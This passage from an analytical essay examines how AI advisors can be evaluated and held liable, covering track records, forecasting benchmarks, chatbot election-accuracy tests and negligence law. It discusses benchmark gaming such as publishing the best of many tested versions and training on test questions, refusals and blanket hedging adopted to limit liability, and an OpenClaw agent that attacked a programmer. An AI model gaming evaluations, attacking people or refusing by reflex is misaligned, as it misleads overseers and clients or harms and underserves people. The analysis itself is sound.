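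Fake reviews can also inflate an agent's reputation. An agent with 40 genuine ratings averaging three stars out of five can reach 4.2 by adding 60 false five-star ratings. Accepting reviews only from paying clients gives limited protection, because the operator can hire its own agent through other accounts. If the platform keeps 2% of each $50 job, a false review costs the operator only the $1 fee. Genuine clients have little reason to spend time writing reviews that mainly benefit strangers. Those who do usually review the advice before they know how it turned out, so even an honest rating may reward flattery.

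A registry is more useful if it records who operates each agent and verifies the operator's legal identity. When an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer programmer, such a record could have immediately identified the person running it. It would also let clients judge an operator by all its agents, including those it had withdrawn. An operator could still start again by forming a new company, but that takes more time and money than opening an account. The registry would also need to record each change of the underlying model, since ratings earned with one version may not predict the performance of the next.

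## Testing advisors and publishing their records

Client reviews mostly record whether people liked the advice. Future clients can use a *track record*, a collected and comparable account of how an advisor's past advice turned out, to judge whether that advice was good. But few human advisors give enough advice to prove that they are slightly better than a competitor.

### How many cases a record needs

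Suppose one broker is right about 90% of shop expansions and another about 92%. An examiner usually wants at most a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of cases needed from each broker is then about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and the figure 7.85 follows from the examiner's two requirements. For 90% and 92%, the answer is about 3,200. A broker who advises 100 owners a year would need 32 years to collect that many cases, but a model can work through 3,200 old ones in a day.

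Large differences take far fewer cases to detect. About 60 cases per advisor are enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 70%, so a person's record may be long enough to identify a bad advisor even if it is too short to rank the good ones. Models have the further advantage that an examiner can give two of them the same cases. If exactly one of the two is right in only 6% of cases, about 1,200 cases are enough to detect the two-point difference.

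When many advisors are compared at once, the best record may be due to luck. If 100 brokers are each right 90% of the time and have 50 past cases each, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them has a perfect record. An owner who hires that broker will still get advice that is right only 90% of the time.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even a long record can mislead if the examiner checks only calibration. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the outcomes are. The forecaster only needs to see each outcome before making the next forecast, and to choose forecasts partly at random.

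Foster published a simpler method in 1999. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. Forecasts of 0% can only turn out too low, and forecasts of 100% only too high. So unless some figure is already exactly right, there must be two neighbouring figures, say 40% and 50%, where the event has happened more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one. The forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between those two. If the event happens, the error grows if the forecast was 40% and shrinks if it was 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right weights, the expected increase and decrease in error nearly cancel whether or not the event happens, and the errors become small relative to the number of forecasts.

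A cleverer test of a single forecaster doesn't help. Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, considered tests that end after a fixed number of outcomes. If someone who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster can do the same by randomizing. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, which sets the probabilities. A forecaster who knew how nature was setting them could pass by reporting them. By the minimax theorem, some random strategy does equally well without that knowledge.

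*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that the trick fails when an examiner compares forecasters on the same events. The examiner multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and sees whose product is larger. In the earlier example, one broker tells every owner "60%", while another reads the accounts and correctly says 80% or 40%. After 35 shops, the informed broker's product will typically be about 20 times as large. An ignorant forecaster, whatever their strategy, has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever having a product 20 times as large as that of someone who states the true probabilities. However, if neither forecaster knows anything, the comparison only identifies the less bad one.

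An examiner shouldn't certify an advisor on calibration alone, even with no reason to suspect a chatbot of running Foster's procedure. The examiner should also compare the advisor's score, such as its Brier score, with that of a rival or a simple rule of thumb on the same questions.

### What published records did to human advisors

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected about 82,000 forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts over some two decades. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical extrapolation, and that those in demand with the media were less accurate than the others. Many whose predictions had failed insisted that they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong. The study is evidence that the market for experts does little to reward accuracy when nobody tracks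 how their forecasts turn out. It did not test the effect of publishing experts' records, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity.

From about 1990 New York published surgeons' death rates after heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and Pennsylvania followed. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% in three years. But a surgeon can also lower their adjusted rate by turning away patients whose risk the adjustment underestimates. If the adjustment puts a patient's risk of dying at 4% but the surgeon can see that it is nearer 10%, refusing that patient protects the surgeon's record.

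Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by also following elderly heart-attack patients whether or not they had the operation. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients than before. The report cards also helped match severely ill patients with hospitals that were better at treating them. But sicker patients fared worse, and overall the policy raised spending and worsened health, at least in the short run.

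Clients can look up American financial advisers' misconduct records for free. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) covers the whole profession from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so the records contained information that clients needed. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year, often at firms with more misconduct. Some firms seemed to specialize in hiring such advisers and serving clients who knew little about finance. Public records do little for people who don't check them, and chatbot users may be even less likely to check than people investing their savings.

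### Live forecasts against skilled people

An AI system's record on old questions may overstate its skill because the answers have leaked. The outcome may have been in its training data, or its search tool may return an article updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that had a Brier penalty of 0.108 on resolved questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. Even this small rate could matter, because leaked answers to about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole lead.

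Questions about future events prevent this, because nobody knows the answers yet. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses such questions. According to Epoch AI, the test takes some from prediction markets and generates others from databases of prices, economic statistics and conflicts.

AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The bot team's result depended heavily on including only the best bots, since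 a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving models with human forecasts from July 2024, mostly made by people who worked alone and rarely updated them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company added that the many data-heavy questions and repeated AI attempts also favour AI. The objection about old human forecasts does not apply to the Metaculus contest, whose professionals compete each season. Its result was also close to a tie.

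In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster De Neufville (2026) describes changing position on language models, having written a year earlier that they could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to bots and people. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but the leaderboard is public.

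ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on its market questions, so they can do well by copying it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many beat that price. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen. None beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, 527 tests at the usual 5% standard would produce about 26 false positives. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. So on these questions, an advisor can match the experts without knowing anything the market doesn't.

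Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The best systems are mostly specialized ones from start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. The first open problem Alexander lists is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A shop owner deciding whether to expand needs one forecast for expanding and another for staying the same size, but only the forecast for the option the owner chooses can be checked against an outcome.

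### Outside tests of chatbot advice

Most people who consult a chatbot want facts and recommendations more than probabilities. Voting rules are a convenient test because the right answer is usually on an official website and a mistake can make someone lose their vote.

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's suggested searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained at least one wrong or outdated fact. About a third of Claude's answers had such an error, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

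NPR reported in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that Anthropic disputed whether the test represented its product. Part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. Both interfaces matter because they serve different clients. Someone who opens Claude's website gets Anthropic's own instructions and safeguards, while a company that builds a voting assistant through the developer interface has to supply many of its own. Testers should therefore specify which interface a published record covers. Publishing the answers from both would let outsiders check whether the results were comparable.

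Error rates also depend heavily on what the examiner counts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news topics, including elections.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, voting logistics | Could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% |
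| Gardner, voting logistics | Any stated fact wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Gardner, all questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI, elections | Fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

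The tests used different questions and products, so the table doesn't show that one examiner was right. A journalist could truthfully report either that 90% of election answers failed or that 5% contained a clear error. For someone choosing a chatbot to ask about voting, the 5.9% is probably the most useful figure, because it counts the mistakes that could keep people from voting.

An advisor's measured error rate also depends on which cases are tested. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examined accuracy, sources and differences between languages. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the dataset contains 400 answers from each model, on ten states chosen partly because their election rules had changed or were in dispute. Choosing states this way is sensible for testing whether chatbots keep up with new rules, but it would probably overstate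 how often an average voter gets a wrong answer. A sample of 400 answers per model is easily enough to distinguish an error rate of 33% from one of 10%, but not 12% from 10%.

Chatbots can also avoid hard cases, much as surgeons can. In Gardner's study, 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Declining to answer is often better than guessing. But if an examiner counts only wrong answers, a chatbot that turns away most Spanish speakers could look safer than one that helps them. A fair record needs to show both how often a chatbot answers wrongly and how often it doesn't answer.

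Health advice is harder to mark right or wrong. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. A language model checks each answer against the criteria, such as whether it tells the user to seek emergency care. The researchers found that this grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. However, OpenAI's own models are among those it tests, and a total score doesn't show how many answers would have hurt someone. A model can also score well on its own without helping patients make good decisions, as the Oxford trial described earlier found.

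In 2025 the British consumer organization Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools, which scored between 55% and 71%. One question deliberately included an error, asking how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in a tax-free savings account when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the error, and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. Including a false assumption in a question is an easy way to test whether an advisor will correct its client. Forty questions are too few, however, to rank tools with similar scores.

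### New versions, chosen results and training to the test

OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks. At that rate, a live test with questions that take three months to resolve always grades a version that clients no longer use. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a project that asked 12 models more than 12,000 election questions over time. The answers shifted noticeably after model updates and after events in the campaign.

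An examiner can run the same private questions on each new version, but has to choose them carefully. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% in three months, based on a test that contained only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the older version had called almost every number prime and the newer one almost none, so neither had much ability to tell primes from other numbers. When the test included other numbers, measured accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

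A developer can also test many versions and publish only the best result. Suppose it tests 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 1,000 questions each. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 91.8%. Luck alone can therefore produce most of the two-point lead that would take 3,200 cases to establish in an honest comparison. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Requiring developers to register each test in advance would let readers see how many attempts they made before publishing a score.

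Training on the test questions themselves is a cruder way to raise a score. Researchers can detect it by testing the model on new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did this for school arithmetic in 2024. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models showed little sign of having memorized the old ones. Training *towards* a test is not always bad. A developer who drilled a model on every state's voting deadlines would improve its advice to voters, but the score would be a less reliable measure of its advice on subjects the developer had not drilled.

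Keeping the questions secret prevents memorization, but then outsiders cannot check whether the marking was fair. An examiner can resolve this by using each set of questions once, publishing it, and writing a new set for the next test. Each new set costs money, so the testing needs ongoing funding.

### Ratings, certificates and standards of truthfulness

A rating lets clients compare advisors, while a certificate shows only that an advisor met some minimum. Certificates give developers no reason to exceed that minimum, but ratings may lead them to spend a lot trying to gain differences in score that are mostly noise. Given the number of cases involved, a few broad grades would suit most advice better than an exact ranking.

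*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed a standard based on *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the AI system could feasibly have known this. Applying the standard does not require proof that a system intended to deceive. One institution could certify systems before release, and another could judge complaints about false statements afterwards. Certification can stop a bad advisor before anyone relies on it, but only complaints will reveal faults that the test missed. Evans and colleagues also warn that whoever decides what counts as true could misuse that power for censorship or propaganda. That risk is small for voting deadlines, which officials already publish, but greater for contested questions of medicine or policy.

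Truthful advice can still serve the wrong party. An accounting firm's assistant might never state anything false about loans and yet mention only those that earn the firm a commission. Banks already check their models for accuracy and risk to the bank, but a model can pass those checks and still exploit customers. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* is meant to address such cases through two of its nine principles. A duty of loyalty requires the product to put the customer's financial interest first, and a duty of vigor requires it to point out rights and options that would help the customer. Each of the nine principles comes with criteria and evaluation procedures. Loyalty is harder to measure than accuracy, but an examiner could change which product pays the firm a commission and see whether the recommendation changes too.

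Any of these schemes can fail if the advisor chooses and pays its own examiner. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A fund financed by all AI developers could similarly pay randomly assigned testers, so that no developer could pick a lenient one.

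### New York's accuracy warning

New York came close to requiring a much simpler disclosure. In 2024 Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers. Two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, then introduced a bill on AI warnings. Its final text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have required generative AI systems to clearly display a notice that their outputs may be inaccurate. The maximum penalty was $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) reports that the bill passed on 9 March 2026.

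Technology companies lobbied the governor, Kathy Hochul, to reject it. In a letter that August, the trade group CCIA (2026) argued that the bill's terms were vague, that a voice assistant might have to repeat the warning before every answer, that people ignore warnings they see too often, and that a compulsory warning could violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Some of these objections concerned wording that lawmakers had already removed. CCIA quoted a requirement to "consistently apprise" users that outputs might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", which appears in an earlier version published by the New York State Senate but not in the final text. Even so, a company that failed to show the notice to a million users could have faced penalties of up to $1 billion.

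Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she supported guardrails on AI but called this bill "inflexible". She thought it might breach free-speech protections because it would have covered artistic and expressive works that nobody expects to be factual. Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry to make the wording flexible and hoped to agree a compromise with the governor in 2027. Some products, including ChatGPT, already display an accuracy warning, while Grok's appears only in its terms of service.

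The notice would have reminded people to check important answers, but it would not have helped them choose an advisor. A chatbot that gets one in three voting answers wrong would have carried the same notice as one that gets one in ten wrong. The penalty was for leaving out the notice, so a company could have complied without making its advice any more accurate. A notice with a measured error rate would be more useful to clients and would give developers a reason to improve. But companies could challenge it more easily, by disputing the choice of questions, the marking and the interface, as Anthropic did with the voting test.

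## How liability changes what advisors do

Unlike New York's proposed notice, liability law can require an advisor who gives careless advice to compensate a client who loses money by following it.

### What a client has to prove

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists four things a patient must prove when suing a doctor for negligence: the doctor had a duty to treat the patient, the doctor fell short of professional standards, that failure caused an injury, and the injury led to losses that a court can compensate. A shop owner suing an accountant over a failed expansion would have to prove the same things. That includes showing that a competent accountant would have spotted the problem and that the owner would then have decided against expanding. The failed expansion alone is weak evidence of negligence, because even sound advice can turn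 out badly.

For a long time, the first item on the list was the hardest to establish for people who had lost only money. Courts readily compensated people for injuries and damaged property, but rarely for *pure economic loss*, a loss of money without either. Careless statements can harm many more people than careless driving, because they can mislead everyone who hears of them. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Clients could sue an advisor for breaking a contract, but many people rely on advice from someone they have no contract with.

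In Hedley Byrne v Heller, a case reported in 1964, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave people who had no contract with their advisor a way to sue over bad advice. isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* recounts that advertising agents had placed orders for a company and were personally liable for the cost. They asked the company's bank, through their own, whether the company was sound. The company's bank gave favourable references "without responsibility", and the agents lost a substantial sum. According to SuperLawGH's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v. Heller & Partners Ltd*, the court held that a duty of care can arise without a contract when someone seeks information from a person with special skill and trusts them to be careful. The skilled person must also know, or have reason to know, that the one asking will rely on the answer, which keeps the number of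 possible claimants small.

The agents still recovered nothing, because the bank had disclaimed responsibility. Since 1977, British courts have been able to set aside disclaimers they find unreasonable. Chatbot developers know that users rely on the answers, so they would probably base much of their defence on the disclaimers in their terms of service.

Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), a negligent advisor is liable only for losses from the risks that the advice was meant to guard against. Accountants had wrongly told a small lender that it could use hedge accounting, which hid swings in its capital. After the accountants discovered the error in 2013, the lender paid more than £32 million to get out of its interest-rate contracts. Two lower courts refused to make the accountants pay for this loss. The Supreme Court held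 them liable because the advice was supposed to show whether the lender could safely use those contracts, but it halved the damages because the lender had pursued its strategy too ambitiously. This test suits a planning assistant sold for a stated purpose better than a general chatbot, which people ask about anything.

Some advisors also owe their clients loyalty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* explains that American investment advisers are fiduciaries, with continuing duties of care and loyalty. Securities brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest whenever they recommend something. Under such rules, a correct forecast does not excuse a recommendation that is unsuitable for the client, such as the owner who pledged the family home.

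Wayne Wang argues in the post that AI needs no separate rules on conflicts of interest, because the conflicts come from how firms make money and existing law covers them. Wang prefers better disclosure to a 2023 proposal, since withdrawn, that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts in their software. The coin-jar experiments are a reason to doubt that disclosure would be enough.

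### Care under negligence and strict liability

Negligence law requires only the care that is worth its cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. An advisor should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the loss it would prevent multiplied by the size of that loss. Under *strict liability*, advisors pay for the harm their mistakes cause, however careful they were.

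Suppose a mistake in a planning assistant's forecast would cost the shop owner $40,000. The accountant can pass the forecast on unread, check it against the books for $800, or check it and also hire a retail specialist for another $1,000.

| What the accountant does | Cost of care | Chance of a harmful mistake | Owner's expected loss, before damages | Accountant's expected cost, negligence | Accountant's expected cost, strict liability |
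|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the forecast on | $0 | 5% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Checks the books | $800 | 2% | $800 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Also hires a specialist | $1,800 | 1% | $400 | $1,800 | $2,200 |

Checking the books costs $800 and prevents $1,200 of expected loss, so the law of negligence requires it. Hiring the specialist as well would cost $1,000 and prevent only another $400 of expected loss. Under either rule, the accountant does best by checking the books without hiring the specialist, but the rules differ on who bears the remaining $800 of expected loss. The owner bears it under negligence, while under strict liability the accountant bears it and will probably charge a higher fee.

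In a negligence case, the court must also judge what extra care would have cost and achieved, which is hard when the dispute is about how a developer should have trained a model. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the developer, who knows more about it.

Strict liability becomes harmful if it covers bad luck as well as mistakes. An expansion with a 70% chance of success is worth $16,000 on average to an owner who stands to gain or lose $40,000. An accountant who had to pay for every failure would expect to lose $12,000 by recommending it, while nobody would sue him over profits the owner never made, so he would advise against it.

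### Advisors who cannot pay or whose mistakes go unnoticed

An advisor is *judgment-proof* if they have too little money to pay the damages. If the accountant has only $10,000, passing the forecast on unread costs him at most 5% of that, or $500, on average. Under either rule, he saves money by not checking. Checking saves him money only if he has at least $16,000 under negligence, or about $26,700 under strict liability. Negligence gives him more reason to check because a check frees him from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes him less likely to have to pay.

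A model has no assets to pay damages with, and a small deployer may have few. In their work on products that injure third parties, Hay and Spier (2005) conclude that when users can't pay the full damages, it can be desirable to make the manufacturer liable for the shortfall. Under that rule, the developer in the example would owe the $30,000 that the accountant could not pay.

Liability also fails if injured clients rarely claim. Kessler's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* cites research finding that only one in 15 patients injured by negligence receives compensation. At that rate, the accountant would expect to pay just $133 for passing on the forecast. Checking would be worthwhile only if at least 40% of harmed owners recovered their losses under negligence, or 67% under strict liability. Courts could in theory multiply the damages by 15, but few accountants could pay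 $600,000.

Kessler also reports that five sixths of the malpractice cases that ended in compensation showed no evidence of negligence. Such mistaken awards weaken doctors' incentive to be careful, because a careful doctor may have to pay anyway. Stored conversations could make AI advice easier to trace than a broker's spoken remarks, if clients can obtain the records and realize that the advice was at fault.

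### What malpractice law did to doctors

Doctors can reduce their legal risk in ways that do little for patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio distinguish "positive" defensive medicine, which is ordering unnecessary tests and treatments, from "negative" defensive medicine, which is avoiding risky procedures that might help. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* describes a hospital study in which providers with average costs of $39,379 had a 0.3% yearly risk of a claim, compared with 1.5% for those with average costs of $19,725. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a doctor who saw these figures would be tempted to order more tests.

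*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used Medicare records of elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 to compare trends in states that changed their malpractice laws with trends in other states. Direct limits on liability, such as caps on damages, reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. The extra treatment that liability had prompted cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

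Some later analyses have not supported that finding. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite two, one of them by Paik and colleagues, in which caps on damages had no detectable effect on Medicare's spending on hospital stays and raised its spending on doctors' fees. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, Paik, Black and Hyman suggest this may be because fear of lawsuits also discourages doctors from offering risky treatments that pay well.

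Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue for malpractice, while their dependants can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares these groups and also uses the closure of base hospitals, which moved some patients into care where they could sue. Immunity reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Their patients were healthier than average, and military doctors, who are more likely to be on salary, may gain less from ordering tests.

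After reviewing more than 100 pieces of evidence, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the use of health care without worsening outcomes. The effects on tests and childbirth are mixed, though, so defensive medicine probably exists, but on a smaller scale than doctors' complaints suggest.

Evidence that liability makes care better is weaker still. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between legal risk and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link. But what the law demands of doctors may matter more than how much they fear it. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena) found signs that treatment improved where states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard.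 According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor.

### Refusals and hedging

A chatbot's developer could respond to liability much as doctors do. It could have the chatbot refuse to answer, as a doctor might avoid a risky operation, or tell every user to see a doctor, as a doctor might order a needless scan.

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 health questions and saves each user an average of $20 in time and unnecessary appointments, but one answer misleads a user and causes $100,000 of harm. The answers do $100,000 more good than harm, but if the developer earns a cent from each, its revenue is only $100. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so it would do better to refuse every question. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if it had taken the required care, so it could keep answering if it trusted a court to agree that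 it had.

Needless hedging is harder to recognize because some hedging is useful. "I'm not sure" helps users if the chatbot says it only when it is likely to be wrong. If the chatbot ends every answer with "Consult a professional," users learn nothing about any particular answer.

Such habits can also become the legal standard. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, 72% said they ordered scans solely to protect themselves. According to the paper, scans for back pain are becoming routine in the first examination. A doctor who then leaves one out appears careless. If all the large developers attached warnings to medical answers, a competitor that gave direct answers would risk looking careless too. A standard that penalized unhelpful refusals as well as errors would reduce the temptation to be defensive, though a user who got no answer would find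 it hard to prove a loss.

### Dividing liability between the developer and the professional

When AI advice passed on by a professional harms a client, a court or legislature has to decide whether the professional or the AI developer pays. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional who consults an AI tool before choosing a safe course or a risky one, such as settling a case or going to trial. The risky course benefits the professional but may harm the client. The tool's recommendation is either reliable, and therefore right, or a hallucination, which is right half the time by chance. The professional can spend resources to check the recommendation, and the developer can spend resources to make the tool more reliable, but buyers cannot see whether the developer has done so.

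In one of the paper's numerical examples, with amounts read as thousands of dollars, the risky course is worth $4,000 to the professional. It has a 30% chance of costing the client $20,000 and the professional $4,000 in reputational damage. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

If the professional is liable, she does not act on the tool's advice when it is reliable less than 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, she checks the advice before taking the risky course. Above 89%, she doesn't check, because hallucinations are too rare to justify spending $200 on it. The developer invests nothing, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but the professional stops checking. The table shows the average total gain per case, after subtracting harm to the client and all costs.

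| Reliability before investment | Professional liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $196, with checks | $0, tool not sold |
| 60% | $1,428, with checks | $1,380, no checks, reliability rises to 72% |
| 80% | $2,044, with checks | $2,189, no checks, reliability rises to 89% |

The best liability rule can change as the technology improves. Making the professional liable works better until the tool is about 65% reliable, and making the developer liable works better after that.

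At 20% reliability, making the developer liable keeps a useful tool off the market. The developer knows that professionals would not check the tool, so to cover the damages it would have to charge more than the tool is worth to them. De Chiara and colleagues also argue that a professional who fears for her reputation may avoid a tool because she knows she won't bother to check it once the developer is liable, but this does not follow from their equations if the tool's price and reliability stay the same. Relieving her of damages also makes it cheaper to use the tool with checks, so if that was worth doing before, it still is.

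The trade-off disappears if buyers can see how reliable the tool is. The developer can then charge for improvements, and making the professional liable gives both the right incentives. Published test results could therefore partly replace liability for developers, provided the tests measure the errors that matter to clients.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the professional liable unless she checked the advice, in which case the developer pays. This rule encourages checking, but professionals may then check low-risk advice just to shift the blame. Once a tool is so reliable that nobody checks it, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. A court would also need proof that the professional checked, and sometimes proof of what she found. Splitting the damages gives each party part of the incentive. If neither party is liable, professionals check too little and developers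 don't invest.

A shop owner who uses a chatbot without an accountant already bears the loss, and so has an incentive to check its advice. But in the example, a check that costs $200 is never worthwhile if it would catch fewer than about 11% of hallucinations, and many owners may catch no more than that in a lease or a set of accounts. In the model, the developer should be liable in that case. The model also assumes that users correctly estimate a tool's reliability. In the experiments described earlier, people overestimated it, which would lead them to check too little even when they bear the loss.

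### Extending professional rules to AI advice

Haupt argues that professional rules should extend to AI because a client needs accurate and complete advice whether a person or a machine gives it. Under those rules, a professional who uses AI would have to be competent to use it. Haupt sees no need to base the duties of care and loyalty on "information fiduciaries", a new category that the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed for technology companies.

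Haupt's approach also offers an answer to the free-speech objection that helped defeat New York's bill. In the United States, a doctor sued for malpractice cannot use freedom of speech as a defense, because the First Amendment does not protect advice that falls below the profession's standards. Haupt would apply the same rule to AI advice given within a professional relationship. That limit would exclude the artistic works that worried Governor Hochul, but also much of what people ask a general chatbot.

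One objection, which Haupt takes from the legal scholars Parchomovsky and Stein, is that malpractice law measures professionals against custom. A doctor who adopts a new tool before colleagues do therefore takes on extra legal risk, so inventors have a reason to prefer small improvements on familiar methods. But courts can overrule custom. In The T. J. Hooper, a 1932 case that Haupt cites, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them.

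The standard becomes unclear once AI diagnoses better than doctors. A doctor who overrides the AI might then look negligent, and Haupt cites work by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau on how liability could lead doctors to rely on AI too much. American lawyers face the opposite problem, since their rules require independent judgement and some commentators think relying blindly on AI breaks those rules. If De Chiara and colleagues are right, a fixed duty to check every answer would help while tools are unreliable but waste money once they become more reliable.

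When an AI system gives advice without a professional, Haupt quotes Frank Pasquale, another legal scholar, who would hold the maker of a diagnostic device to the standards of the doctor it replaces. Haupt also thinks product liability law could handle more autonomous systems. Under one American test, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Another test, which is close to Hand's algebra, compares the product's risks with its usefulness. A court applying this second test to a planning assistant might ask whether better calibration training would have prevented enough bad loans to justify its cost.

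## Who pays for bad AI advice: cases and proposals

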